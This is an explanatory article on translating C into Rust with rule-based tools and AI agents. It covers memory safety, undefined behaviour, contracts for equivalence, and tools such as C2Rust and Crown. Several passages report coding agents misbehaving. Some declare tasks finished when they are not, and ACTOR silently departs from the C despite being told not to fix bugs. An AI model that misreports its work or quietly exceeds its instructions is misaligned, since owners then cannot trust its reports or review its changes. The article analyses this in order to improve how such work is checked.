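# C-to-Rust translation as a test of trustworthy coding agents

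## C, Rust and why translation between them can be measured

C-to-Rust translation means producing a Rust program that does what a given C program does. C dates from the early 1970s, and it and its descendant C++ still underlie operating systems, cryptographic libraries, network software and the controllers inside machines. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, is a language for the same low-level work, but its compiler (the program that turns source text into something a machine can run) rejects most code that could misuse memory. Organisations translate C into Rust to remove a whole class of security holes from software they depend on.

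Some translators apply fixed rules, while others use language models, increasingly as agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, edits files and runs programs until it judges that it has met a goal. That judgement can be wrong, and on most large programming jobs it takes a lot of work to check. Translation is an exception because the old program still runs, so anyone can compare the new one with it.

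### Memory errors in C

C makes the programmer responsible for keeping every read and write inside the right piece of memory. The function below checks a password and follows an example from *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach's 2026 keynote from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

```c
int check(const char *typed) {
    int success = 0;
    char buff[8];
    strcpy(buff, typed);
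    if (strcmp(buff, "s3cr8tpw") == 0) success = 1;
    return success;
}
```

The array `buff` has room for eight characters. The library function `strcpy` copies the typed text into it until the text ends, even if the array is already full. If the compiler has placed `success` directly after `buff`, the last letter of a nine-letter word is written into `success`, which is then no longer zero, and the function accepts a wrong password. A second fault is easier to miss. C marks the end of a text with an extra zero byte, so even the correct password needs nine bytes and overruns the array by one. This usually does no visible harm, because the extra byte is zero.

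Longer inputs write further past the end of the buffer. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists a crash as one consequence of such a write. In worse cases, an attacker overwrites the function's return address to make the machine run code of their choosing.

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to access. Writing past the end of an array violates memory safety. So does use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory but keeps its address and uses it later, when the memory may hold something else. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a case in which the Edge browser took the address of a buffer, then ran a step that could trigger a web page's JavaScript. That JavaScript could discard the buffer before the browser used it.

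Memory errors are commonly estimated to make up about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ systems, based on companies' counts from their own products. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that share among the vulnerabilities the company assigns a CVE, a public identification number, each year. The share had hardly changed in over a decade, despite code review, training and analysis tools. *Memory safety*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, reports the same share among 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015, and half of those memory errors were use-after-free. Both counts cover only bugs that somebody found in very large programs under constant attack, so the share may not hold for a small C library that nobody has studied.

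The share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors is not fixed. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that it had fallen below 20% in Google's phone operating system for the first time, after several years in which developers wrote more and more of the new code in Rust. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release, compared with a historical rate near 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One case is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the gap is so large that it would remain wide even if the estimate were well off. A more serious limitation for translation is that Android's developers designed that code in Rust from the start, and old C code translated by a machine may not be as safe.

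### Undefined behaviour

When the password function overruns its array, the result is undefined behaviour, which means the program has broken a rule of the language and the C standard requires no particular outcome. Much undefined behaviour is deliberate, according to Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft from a study group of the C standards committee. Catching a write such as `a[x] = 0` when `x` is 42 and the array has five elements would mean checking `x` at every access and keeping track of every array's size. C's designers wanted speed and a simple compiler, so the language requires no check.

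Compilers exploit the gap to optimise code. If a program performs `a[x] = 0` on that array and later checks whether `x` is greater than 5, the compiler may delete the check and any code under it that produces no visible output. It can do this because the check could succeed only if the program had already broken the rules. Svoboda notes that such bugs often stay hidden in the less optimised builds that programmers use during development, and so get past many tests.

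For a translator, this means that the C program has no defined behavior to preserve on some inputs. The password function is an awkward case because the correct password is itself one of those inputs. Wallach showed how Google's Gemini model translated the original example. The translation accepts the correct password and no longer accepts a long wrong one. The programmer plainly wanted this behavior, but the C standard doesn't require any of it.

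### Ownership, borrowing and unsafe code

Rust prevents memory errors mainly through rules on which part of a program may hold, change or free a value at a given time. Rust's *What Is Ownership*, a chapter of the language's official book, states the core of them: every value has exactly one owner, and when the owner goes out of scope the program frees the value. The compiler rejects this five-line program:

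```rust
fn main() {
    let first = String::from("hello");
    let second = first;
    println!("{first}");
}
```

The third line moves the text from `first` to `second`. If both names stayed valid, both would free the same memory at the end, which is a memory error. Rust therefore treats `first` as invalid after the move, and the compiler stops at the fourth line with the message "borrow of moved value". The natural C counterpart, two pointers to one piece of memory, compiles without errors or warnings.

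Code that needs a value without owning it can borrow it through a reference. Under the rules in Rust's *References and Borrowing*, a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it at any moment, and no reference may outlive the value. The compiler enforces these rules and so prevents use-after-free, which requires an address that outlives its value. Array positions often depend on input that arrives only when the program runs, so safe Rust checks each array access as it happens and halts the program with a panic, a controlled crash, if the position is out of range.

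Plenty of correct C breaks these rules, so translating it line by line into safe Rust often fails. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) give an example from a JavaScript interpreter. The C code for regular expressions keeps pointers in a shared record so that an error handler can find the memory and free it. The Rust version drops those fields because Rust's ownership rules take care of freeing the memory, and every function that used the record had to change as a result.

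Rust also allows unsafe code, which is marked with the keyword `unsafe` and makes the programmer, rather than the compiler, responsible for some of the memory-safety rules. The Rust book lists five operations that require it. The most important here is following a raw pointer, a bare memory address as in C, which may be null or stale and which the compiler does not check. Another is calling a function marked unsafe, which includes most C functions called from Rust. The compiler's other checks still apply inside an unsafe block, so ordinary references there must obey the borrowing rules.

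Safe Rust is Rust without unsafe code. Its guarantee holds provided the libraries it uses are sound. This condition matters because parts of Rust's standard library wrap unsafe code in functions that are safe to call. About 4% of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks, according to Vander Stoep. The near-miss mentioned above was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust.

Existing C programs call a library through its C interface, meaning the function names, argument types and memory layouts they expect. If a Rust translation keeps this interface, those programs need not change. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, point out that keeping the interface requires some unsafe code and limits how far a translator can reorganise the library. But it also lets the owners of a large system replace it one library at a time.

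### What safe Rust leaves open

Memory safety covers less than the word "safe" suggests. The Rust project's guide to unsafe code lists deadlock, leaking memory, aborting, and deleting the production database among the things the language counts as safe. The language reference page *Behavior not considered unsafe* adds that a logic error in safe code can still lead to incorrect results, panics or a program that never ends. The compiler accepts a function that calls itself without limit, and the program crashes when it runs out of stack space. Arithmetic that exceeds the range of its type panics in a debug build, but may silently wrap round to a wrong number in a release build.

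A panic is much better than an attacker running code, but it can still disrupt a service. Wallach traces an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to a call to `unwrap`, a Rust operation that takes the value out of a container and panics if the container is empty.

Wrong answers are the larger concern for translation. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, re-tested the published output of eleven translators that use language models. One of the C functions computes hexagonal numbers as n(2n − 1). Its Rust translation adds up the odd numbers from 1 to 2n − 1, which gives n². For n = 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. The two agree at 0 and 1 but at no larger number. The Rust version is memory-safe, and no compiler would reject it. An agent could also produce safe Rust by replacing the body of every function with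 "return zero".

### Why rewriting by hand is rare

Automatic translation matters partly because rewriting old C by hand is expensive. Wallach's keynote cites one industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line, but gives no derivation, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Okhravi and colleagues add three other obstacles: the need to keep performance, the certificates that some software must hold, and the other programs that rely on it. Organisations mostly do what Android did, writing new code in Rust and gradually replacing the most exposed old parts. DARPA funds work on automating the translation of the remaining C through its TRACTOR program because, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, tools for finding bugs have not been enough.

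Agents have made translation much less expensive. Wang and colleagues used Reboot, a system of cooperating agents, to translate six interpreters of about 6,000 to 23,000 lines each into safe Rust. Each translation cost between $460 and $1,780, took 28 to 90 hours, and needed 1 to 11 brief interventions by a person. At $1,000 a line, translating the smallest by hand would have cost about $6 million. But the agents' translations are not equivalent to manual ones. Each passed all the tests that Reboot had access to while it worked, but only 62% to 92% of a separate set that it never had access to.

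### The old program as an oracle

That gap measures how incomplete the work was when it was reported finished, and few other large programming tasks make this so easy to measure. If an agent builds a new application from a written request, someone has to decide what the request meant and then write tests for it. In translation, the original program already defines most of the correct behavior. Testers call the source of correct answers an oracle, and here the oracle is usually the C program. Both programs are given the same input, and the Rust program's output should match the C program's. Nobody has to work out the expected result by hand, and the agent had no part in writing the C program that produces it.

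The Rust compiler adds a different kind of check. It applies the same strict rules to every translator, regardless of how confidently an agent reports success. This matters because agents do misreport. Wang and colleagues expected that a worker agent would sometimes declare a task done when it was not, so they designed Reboot to require separate validation, including compiling and running the tests, before moving on.

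Evaluators can also measure partial success. When Reboot's worker added regular expressions to the JavaScript interpreter, the number of passing tests rose from 122 of 168 to 129, 143, 150 and finally 168 over successive attempts. Evaluators can therefore tell a nearly complete translation from one that is far from working, which they couldn't do with only a pass-or-fail result.

The C program serves as the oracle, but it may itself be wrong. Hassnain counted 160 defects in the eleven translators' output, where a defect is a mechanism that makes the Rust give a wrong output or crash where the C's behaviour is defined. In 12 of them, the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded expected answer and the C does not. One of these is in a small text-buffer library, where the Rust is correct and the C is faulty, but it counts as a defect because the C is the oracle. In a set of 100 programming exercises,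 the C failed to reproduce the official expected outputs for 7. Agreement with the C is therefore evidence of fidelity, and only indirect evidence that anyone wants the result. Somebody has to decide what "the same behaviour" should mean in such cases before the work starts.

Wallach observes that old codebases often lack good test suites, and that evidence of equivalence is harder to produce than the translation itself. Having the original C program as an oracle helps, since anyone can invent an input and see what the C does with it, but someone still has to find an input that exposes a defect. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations that Hassnain found. For 81 of these, the published check had never compared the two programs on such an input.

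The available checks can be roughly ordered from weakest to strongest. The first is that the Rust compiles, which shows that its types and ownership are valid but not that it computes the right results. The second is that it contains no unsafe code, so the compiler guarantees memory safety for the whole program, provided its libraries are sound. The third is that it passes tests, a finite list of inputs with known answers. The fourth is that it agrees with the C on generated inputs, perhaps millions of them, most of which a person wouldn't have thought to try. The strongest is a proof of equivalence, which shows that the two programs agree on every input for which the C program's behaviour is defined, within the limits of the proof's assumptions. A translation can pass a stronger check and fail a weaker one. For example, a program full of raw pointers may match the C on every generated input.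 The hexagonal-number function has the opposite problem. It compiles, is memory-safe, and would pass any test suite that tried only 0 and 1, but it isn't equivalent to the C.

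## Deciding what the translation must preserve

A running C program prints text, writes files, returns an exit code, takes a certain time and crashes on certain inputs. No Rust translation matches all of this, and few owners would want one that did. Whoever orders the translation has to say which of these behaviors it must preserve. Otherwise the translator decides, and an agent may decide differently from one function to the next.

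### A definition of equivalence

Let C(x) be the result of running the C program on input x, and R(x) the result of running the Rust program on the same input. Let D be the set of inputs on which the C program's behaviour is defined. The two programs are equivalent if

R(x) = C(x) for every x in D.

The "result" includes the output, the exit code and any other effect that the owner has named in advance. Exit codes are easy to forget. *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* (corrode, 2026) describes a bug in uutils, a project to rewrite the GNU coreutils (basic Linux commands such as `cp` and `sort`) in Rust. The uutils version of `chmod -R`, which changes the permissions of many files at once, returned the exit code for the last file only, so it could fail on half the files and still report success to the script that ran it. A tester who compared only the standard output would have missed this.

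For DARPA's TRACTOR program, Okhravi and colleagues compare standard output, error output, exit codes and changes to files. For a library, they also compare the state it returns to its caller. A test can specify a pattern instead of exact text when an exact match would be too strict, as with floating-point numbers. They measure speed separately, so a slow translation can still count as correct.

The equation assumes that the C program has one correct result per input, which isn't always true. In a call such as `f(a(), b())`, C does not fix which argument the program evaluates first. If `a` prints "a" and `b` prints "b", then "ab" and "ba" are both correct. Rust always evaluates arguments from left to right, so it prints "ab". Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, handle such cases by defining correctness as refinement,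 which means that every behaviour of the Rust program must also be a behaviour of the C program. If the C program has only one behaviour on some input, this is equivalent to the equation above. On undefined inputs the C program may do anything, so the Rust program may too.

Kim and colleagues narrow D further by letting the user state which inputs are valid. For example, if a function's callers never pass it an empty list, the user can exclude empty lists from the comparison.

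Many papers use "equivalence" more loosely. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) reports complete "semantic equivalence" on eight projects, meaning that the translations passed the projects' original end-to-end tests. Passing these tests shows agreement on only a small part of D. Okhravi and colleagues rely on the same kind of evidence but state that they do not claim logical equivalence.

### Undefined behaviour that users rely on

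The definition sets no requirements for inputs outside D, but users may have some. When C leaves a program's behavior undefined, the compiled program still does something, and sometimes it does the same thing for years.

The C function `memcpy` copies a block of memory, and its behaviour is undefined if the source and destination overlap. The GNU C library, glibc, used to copy upwards from the lowest address, which happens to work when a program moves data a short way down in memory, but a faster version changed the order. Torvalds (2011), in *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas*, reported that the change had broken existing programs, including the Flash player. He accepted that the behaviour was "technically" undefined but asked for overlapping copies to work anyway, because people had at least tested their programs with the old behaviour. The maintainers of the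 Linux distribution Fedora received a similar report, which LWN's *Glibc change exposing bugs* describes as marked "not a bug". Both positions are reasonable, and they differ on whether the C standard or the programs people actually run should be the reference.

Such dependence can last for decades. *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* read each vehicle's wheel sizes from a data file, but the entry for one seaplane lacked them. The game used whatever values the previous vehicle had left in memory, and this worked for twenty years. PC Gamer's *A Windows 11 update revealed a 2-decade old bug* (2025) reports that a Windows update then overwrote that memory, and the game launched the plane into deep space. A translator couldn't reproduce this behaviour in safe Rust, because the compiler rejects any read of a variable that the program hasn't set. It would have to choose a wheel size, but nothing in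 the C code indicates the right one.

Okhravi and colleagues take the compiled program as their reference, under the rule that "C means what LLVM does" (LLVM is the compiler toolkit they use). If the compiled C reliably gives some output on their test machine, the Rust should give the same output, even where the C standard requires nothing. In practice, they exclude tests that they know involve undefined behaviour from the automatic score. This is sensible, because the rule is sometimes impossible to follow. Schesch and Ernst (2026) point out in *Agentic C to Rust translation* that the actual behaviour of such code may depend on the compiler, libraries, operating system and processor, and that no Rust program is guaranteed to reproduce it.

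### Four contracts

An owner can settle most of these questions by choosing one of four contracts, which differ in what must match the C and therefore in how to check the result.

| Contract | What must match the C | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-identical output | Everything named in advance, bugs included | Automatic comparison on any input, with every difference a failure |
| Drop-in library | The C interface and the result of each call | The same calls to both libraries; existing C programs run with the new one |
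| Idiomatic redesign | The visible behaviour of the whole program | Comparison of whole programs; single functions only where someone has matched them up |
| Repaired program | Everything except an agreed list of changes | Comparison outside the list; new tests for the items on it |

The case for byte-identical output is that other software may depend on any detail of it. In GNU `kill`, the command `kill -1` means "send signal 1", and the user must also name a process to receive it. The uutils version, written in Rust, took −1 as the target, which on Linux means every process the user can see. A typing error could shut down everything the user was running. corrode lists this among 44 security flaws published in April 2026. A surprising number of them arose because the Rust version behaved differently from GNU and scripts relied on the GNU behaviour. People rewrote these commands, so the risk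 isn't limited to AI.

The uutils developers do aim for this contract; uutils' *coreutils 0.1.0* describes any difference from GNU as a bug. The standard is demanding, and their August 2026 release passed 645 of the 690 tests in GNU's own suite, according to Linuxiac's *Rust-Based uutils Coreutils 0.10 Reaches 93.5% GNU Compatibility*. Under this contract, the translator must also copy faults that nobody wants.

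A drop-in library lets a large system move to Rust gradually, but good Rust style can break the C interface. Schesch and Ernst tested C2SaferRust, which turned a raw pointer in a function's signature into a safe Rust slice, a reference that carries its own length. The function became safer, but the C test programs could no longer link to the library. A translator also can't tell from the source alone that the owner wants a drop-in library. When Schesch and Ernst gave their agent, ACTOR, the instructions meant for stand-alone programs, only 4 of 149 libraries passed, because the agent wrote Rust that compiled but offered no functions that C could call. When they used the library instructions on stand-alone programs, 59 of 61 passed.

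An idiomatic redesign suits an owner whose programmers will maintain the Rust for years. The translator may reorganise functions and data structures, which often makes it possible to avoid unsafe code. But idiomatic types bring new assumptions. Rust's ordinary text type holds only valid UTF-8, the usual encoding of Unicode text, while Unix commands work on arbitrary bytes. The uutils version of `comm`, which compares two sorted files line by line, converted its input to text and silently replaced every invalid byte, so it corrupted binary files that GNU `comm` handles correctly. The code looked natural to a Rust programmer, and only input containing invalid UTF-8 would have exposed the fault.

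A repaired program suits owners who translate mainly for security. *Heimdall* (2026) specifies what such a translation must preserve for eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its "conditional" equivalence requires the C and the Rust to behave the same only on safe paths, where every call to a kernel helper function succeeds. The Rust may also fill a buffer with zeros where the C left old memory contents, which stops a leak of kernel addresses.

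Translation doesn't automatically fix faults in the original program, however. *SafeTrans* (2025) examined translations of C programs with known arithmetic overflows and found that the overflows often remained in the Rust. Rust has functions that check for overflow, but the models, which are now old, used them in only 0.15% of their correct translations. An owner who wants a fault removed should therefore name it and write a test for it, since the C program can't be used to determine the correct result.

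### DARPA's greeting program

Wallach gives a three-line program that shows how the contracts diverge.

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    printf("Hello, %s\n", argv[1]);
}
```

The C program greets whoever the user names on the command line. With the argument `Ada`, it prints "Hello, Ada". If the user gives no name, `argv[1]` is a null pointer, which points to nothing, and passing it to `printf` as text is undefined behaviour.

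On most machines the program won't crash in that case, although the slide says it will. Harris (2011), in *strlen() and NULL pointer checks*, notes that glibc and the C libraries of macOS and the BSD systems print "(null)", while Solaris crashes. The glibc manual, quoted in glibc's *Bug libc/10818* (2009), calls this "more useful than crashing". Even on one machine, the result can depend on the format string. Drepper (2005), in *too agressive printf optimization*, reported that the GCC compiler ignored this special treatment when it optimised a `printf` whose format was only `%s\n`. Deleting the word "Hello" from the program could therefore turn a harmless "(null)" into a crash.

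C2Rust, a translator that applies fixed rules, turns the program into more than thirty lines of Rust. Without its type conversions, the central line is:

```rust
printf(c"Hello, %s\n".as_ptr(), *argv.offset(1));
```

This unsafe code passes the same null pointer to the same C function, so it prints "(null)" or crashes just as the C does.

The hand-written version on the slide prints an empty name instead. As printed there it doesn't compile, because it supplies a reference to a string where Rust expects the string itself. A small change fixes that:

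```rust
fn main() {
    let name = std::env::args().nth(1).unwrap_or_default();
    println!("Hello, {name}");
}
```

For a third input, suppose the user types the name José on a system that uses the older Latin-1 encoding. The byte for "é" is not valid UTF-8. The C program passes the byte through unchanged, which is defined behaviour. Both Rust versions read their arguments with `std::env::args`, which panics on invalid Unicode.

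| Argument | C with glibc | Literal Rust | Hand-written Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Ada` | Hello, Ada | Hello, Ada | Hello, Ada |
| none (undefined in C) | Hello, (null) | Hello, (null) | Hello, and an empty name |
| `José` in Latin-1 | Hello, and the original bytes | panic | panic |

So each version is equivalent to the C if, and only if, the owner restricts the valid inputs to Unicode. The missing argument doesn't affect this, because it lies outside D. The literal version also satisfies the byte-identical contract, even if the owner extends it to what the compiled program happens to do. The hand-written version fails that extended contract but is a good idiomatic redesign. The drop-in contract doesn't apply, since no other program calls this one as a library.

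The hand-written version is also a proper repair only if it does what the owner wants when the name is missing. The owner might want an empty greeting, or an error message with a non-zero exit code, as most command-line tools give. A third option is to exit without printing anything, as Google's Gemini's translation of the password program on the next slide does. The C code gives no reason to prefer any of these.

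### Where ACTOR differed from the C

ACTOR translates a whole project and then tests the result against the original C code. In its best run on the TRACTOR benchmark, it passed 325 of 338 test cases. Schesch and Ernst traced ACTOR's failures to 30 causes, more than one of which could affect the same translation.

| Cause | Count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined behaviour | 3 | The C gave `scanf` the wrong type, called `atoi` on a number out of range, or wrote past the end of an array |
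| Macros | 3 | Two translations had the wrong default build setting; one was empty |
| Configuration | 1 | An illegal hyphen in a name stopped the Rust from compiling |
| Input processing | 9 | The Rust read input that the C cut short or split, or rejected input that the C accepted |
| Underspecified behaviour | 2 | The programs treated an empty search pattern or an empty city name differently |
| Truncated output | 12 | The Rust copied only part of the data, such as 16 bytes out of 32 |

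All 12 truncations come from a single run on one program, a digital-signature scheme called SPHINCS+ that compiles into 128 variants. They may well be one mistake counted 12 times, so truncation may not be the largest problem despite its count. Another run of ACTOR, with a different agent framework, passed all 128 variants.

A contract should also specify which build of the C program is the reference. In the case of the empty translation, the C program did all its work inside `assert()`, a macro for development checks that is normally removed from the finished build. ACTOR translated the finished build, which no longer contained any of that work.

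Schesch and Ernst call the Rust behaviour arguably better than the C behaviour in 11 of the 30 cases. These are all nine cases under input processing and both under underspecified behaviour. In two of the 11, the C program split a long input line and treated the second half as a new, meaningless command, while the Rust program read the whole line. In three others, the C program ignored everything after a zero byte. The benchmark counted all 11 as failures because the output differed.

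Some of the 11 are less clear than others. In two cases, the C accepted any input that began with a number, while the Rust rejected input such as "10ms" as invalid. A user with "10ms" in a settings file may have relied on the C reading it as 10. In another, the C printed its entire input when the search pattern was empty, while the Rust prompted for another pattern. The standard Unix search tool `grep` also matches every line when its pattern is empty, so the C programmer may have intended that behavior.

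### Whether a silent fix is what was intended

Suppose an agent translates the program that splits long lines, and the Rust version no longer splits them. Nobody asked for this change, and the agent doesn't mention it. Has the agent done what was intended?

Arguably, it has. The person who wrote the C surely did not want half a line to run as a command. Schesch and Ernst call correctness "unknowable" because it depends on what the original programmers intended, and they treat agreement with the C as an imperfect substitute. On this view, the Rust is closer to the real goal than the C was. Likewise, the password program's owner would hardly want its buffer overflow copied.

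The opposite answer is that the agent did not do what it was told, whatever the merits of the new behaviour. ACTOR's prompt asked for byte-identical output and said "Do NOT fix bugs in the original C code". Schesch and Ernst don't say whether the agent noticed the differences, and some may be accidental. For instance, Rust strings can contain a zero byte, so ordinary Rust code reads past one even if the agent never decided to improve on the C. An agent that did notice would still know little about the program's users, because it sees the source code and perhaps some tests, but not the scripts that depend on the old behaviour.

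Letting agents depart from the C whenever they think they can do better would also remove much of what makes translation easy to check. A fix and a mistake both appear as a mismatch between outputs, so a person would have to examine each mismatch and decide which it is. Schesch and Ernst list automating that decision as future work. The owner wouldn't learn of changes on inputs that no test covers.

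The second answer is stronger wherever the owner has stated a contract, and the main problem is that the agent changes behaviour without telling the owner. Okhravi and colleagues are unsure how a translator should best handle undefined behaviour, but they consider silently changing what a function does the worst option, worse even than preserving the fault. An agent can avoid doing this by translating the long-line bug faithfully and reporting it, so that the owner can fix it in a separate change.

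*Heimdall* is stricter about bugs on safe paths. It reports the disagreement as a bug, and the owner must correct the C before the system will certify the two programs as equivalent. This takes longer, but afterwards the C is again a valid oracle for every input on which the two programs must agree. Memory errors are harder to postpone, because a faithful copy may need unsafe code. In those cases the agent has to choose a new behaviour, and the owner needs a list of those choices to review.

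## Translating by rule

A translator that applies fixed rules rewrites a given C construct the same way wherever it occurs, so it can't silently fix a bug in one function and copy the same bug in the next. The best-known such translator is C2Rust. According to Galois' *C2Rust*, the companies Galois and Immunant have developed it for more than a decade. The tool's documentation, Immunant's *C2Rust*, describes the output as unsafe Rust that closely mirrors the C, and states that the primary goal is to preserve functionality. Other tools or people then have to make the output safe.

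### From C source to unsafe Rust

C2Rust needs the exact command that compiles each C file, because the build options in that command determine which code is compiled. It passes the file and the command to a library from Clang, the C compiler in the LLVM toolkit. Galois says it used this library because type-checking C is difficult and its programmers did not want to reimplement it.

Clang's preprocessor first edits the source as plain text, pasting in header files, replacing each macro (a named snippet of code) with its definition, and dropping any code that the build options switch off. Clang then parses the resulting text into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of each statement fit together, and attaches a type to every expression. C2Rust walks through this tree and builds a matching Rust tree.

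Most C statements have an obvious Rust counterpart, but `goto`, which jumps to a labelled line, has none. The fragment below enters its loop at `middle` if the program is resuming earlier work, and at `top` otherwise.

```c
    if (resume) goto middle;
top:
    read_block();
middle:
    decode_block();
    if (more()) goto top;
```

C2Rust rebuilds such code from loops and branches with Relooper, an algorithm that it takes from the Emscripten compiler. Where ordinary loops don't fit, the Rust program gets an extra variable that records which block to run next. In simplified form, the result looks like this:

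```rust
let mut next = if resume != 0 { 2 } else { 1 };
loop {
    match next {
        1 => { read_block(); next = 2; }
        _ => { decode_block(); if more() == 0 { break; } next = 1; }
    }
}
```

The Rust code does the same work in the same order, but a reader has to trace `next` to see how. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *Translating bzip2 with c2rust*, about moving a compression library to Rust, adds that such jumps occur mostly in speed-critical code, where the rebuilt version can't always run as fast as the original.

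C2Rust finally prints the Rust tree as source text. The following C function moves money between two accounts:

```c
void transfer(int *from, int *to, int amount) {
    if (amount <= 0) return;
    *from -= amount;
    *to += amount;
}
```

A translation by hand in C2Rust's style, with comments added, looks like this:

```rust
#[no_mangle]                         // keeps the name that C callers use
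pub unsafe extern "C" fn transfer(   // callable from C; unsafe to call from Rust
    mut from: *mut libc::c_int,      // int * becomes a raw pointer
    mut to: *mut libc::c_int,
    mut amount: libc::c_int,         // the same size as int in C
) {
    if amount <= 0 as libc::c_int {  // spells out the type that Clang attached
        return;
    }
    *from -= amount;                 // the compiler does not check this address
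    *to += amount;
}
```

This version makes the same memory accesses as the C. If both pointers hold the same address, it subtracts the amount and adds it back, leaving the balance unchanged. If either pointer is null, the behaviour is undefined, as in the C. The function is no safer than the original, but it keeps the same C interface. Peng, Kasikci and colleagues (2026) relied on that interface in *Hayroll* to run C test programs directly against C2Rust's output.

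In *Where Does the Performance Go?*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) translated twelve projects with C2Rust, and 99.8% of the resulting functions were unsafe to call. Galois describes the usual practice as running C2Rust and then having experts do the rest by hand, as Immunant did with the video decoder dav1d.

### Macros, build options and unsupported code

The preprocessor runs before translation, so the Rust contains neither the programmer's macros nor code that only other build options would include. Peng and colleagues show this in a function from LibmCS, a mathematics library for critical systems. The C function calls a macro, `GET_FLOAT_WORD(jx, x)`, to read the bits of a floating-point number. The C2Rust version contains the macro's body instead, including a loop that runs only once, which C programmers use to make a macro behave like a single statement. It also omits a line that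 one build option would have included.

The translation therefore fits one platform and one configuration. Immunant's documentation warns that code translated on one platform may not work on another. If C2Rust were given the commands for a release build, it would also drop the contents of every `assert()`, as happened in ACTOR's empty translation.

Hayroll restores much of this without changing C2Rust. It works out which build options include each line of C, then picks a few sets of options that together cover every line and runs C2Rust once for each set. Before each translation, it marks macro uses in the C with strings that don't affect what the program does. C2Rust translates these strings along with everything else, so Hayroll can find them in the Rust, turn the marked code into Rust functions or macros, and merge the translations into one program that uses Rust's own build switches.

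On about 63,000 lines of C, Hayroll kept 53% of all macro uses. Among macros that expand to a complete piece of syntax, such as an expression or a statement, it kept 74%. Macro uses it didn't keep stay expanded, as in plain C2Rust output. Results depended heavily on how the C programmers had used macros, with 96% kept in LibmCS and 42% in the compression library zlib. LibmCS has four build options, which allow 16 combinations, but four runs were enough. Zlib had too many options to explore, so Peng and colleagues had to choose five by hand.

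C2Rust can't translate all C code. The documentation for version 0.22.1 says that the tool prints a warning and tries to skip any function it can't translate. It also suggests removing optimisation settings from the build commands, because they can introduce built-in functions that C2Rust doesn't support. Peng and colleagues had to leave out complex numbers because the slightly older version 0.20.0 couldn't translate them. From 100 small C programs in a benchmark, they kept only the 33 that compiled in C, went through C2Rust, and then compiled and passed their tests in Rust. Some of the other 67 failed as C programs, so C2Rust's failure rate is lower than 67%, but even small programs often need some repair first.

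### Laertes and Crown

Several tools start from C2Rust's output and try to replace its raw pointers with types that the compiler can check. Laertes, presented in *Translating C to Safer Rust* (Emre, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021), rewrites raw pointers as references, compiles the program, and uses the compiler's error messages to search for a set of changes that the compiler accepts. It converts about 11% of raw pointers, according to a figure cited in *Translating C To Rust* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

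Zhang, David and colleagues (2023), in *Ownership guided C to Rust translation*, object that this search reveals nothing about the program except that the new version compiles. Their tool, Crown, works out which pointer owns each piece of memory before it changes any code. For each pointer p at each point in the program, it creates a variable O(p), which is 1 if p owns the memory it points to and 0 if it doesn't. Each statement in the program limits the values these variables can take. For example, a pointer that receives newly allocated memory must own it, and so must a pointer that the program frees. An assignment can pass ownership on but can't duplicate it. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy all these conditions.

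Two lines that add a node to the front of a linked list show what the solver finds:

```c
node->next = list->head;
list->head = node;
```

At the start, `node` owns the new memory and `list->head` owns the old list. The first line moves ownership of the old list to `node->next`, and the second moves ownership of the new node to `list->head`. Each piece of memory has exactly one owner throughout, as Rust requires. Crown therefore gives both fields the type `Option<Box<Node>>`. `Box` is a pointer that owns its memory, and `Option` allows the field to hold no node, like a null pointer in C.

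The analysis becomes harder when two pointers, p and q, refer to the same node. If the program gives `p->next` ownership of something, `q->next` reaches the same memory and may appear to own it too. Working out which pointers coincide is very difficult in large programs, so Crown avoids the question by requiring

O(p) ≥ O(p->next).

A pointer inside a node can then own memory only if the pointer to that node is also an owner. Since p and q can't both own the node, they can't both lead to an owner. This condition is stricter than Rust's rules, so Crown sometimes rejects a solution that the compiler would accept. In return, Crown analyses half a million lines in under ten seconds.

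Zhang and colleagues compared Laertes and Crown on 20 programs. They counted only pointers that the program can use to change data and that point to single items rather than arrays. The medians and totals for Laertes, and the total for Crown, are calculated from the paper's figures for each program.

| Program | Pointers | Converted by Laertes | Converted by Crown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVL tree library | 8 | 0% | 100% |
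| bzip2 | 126 | 14.3% | 26.2% |
| lodepng | 227 | 46.3% | 44.9% |
| brotli | 846 | 0% | 21.4% |
| Median of 20 programs | | about 2% | 37.3% |
| All 20 programs together | 2,415 | about 14% | about 29% |

The median makes Crown look better than it is, because it counts a tree library with eight pointers as much as brotli, a compressor with 846. The total is a better guide to how Crown would do on a large project. Crown does worst on programs that use custom memory management, for instance by allocating one large block and dividing it among many pointers. It also leaves array pointers raw, because a safe Rust slice needs a length and Crown doesn't infer one. All the converted programs compiled, and the six with test suites passed their tests.

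### The aliasing limit

Better analysis alone won't convert most of the remaining pointers. Suppose a tool rewrites `transfer` with references:

```rust
fn transfer(from: &mut i32, to: &mut i32, amount: i32) {
    if amount <= 0 { return; }
    *from -= amount;
    *to += amount;
}
```

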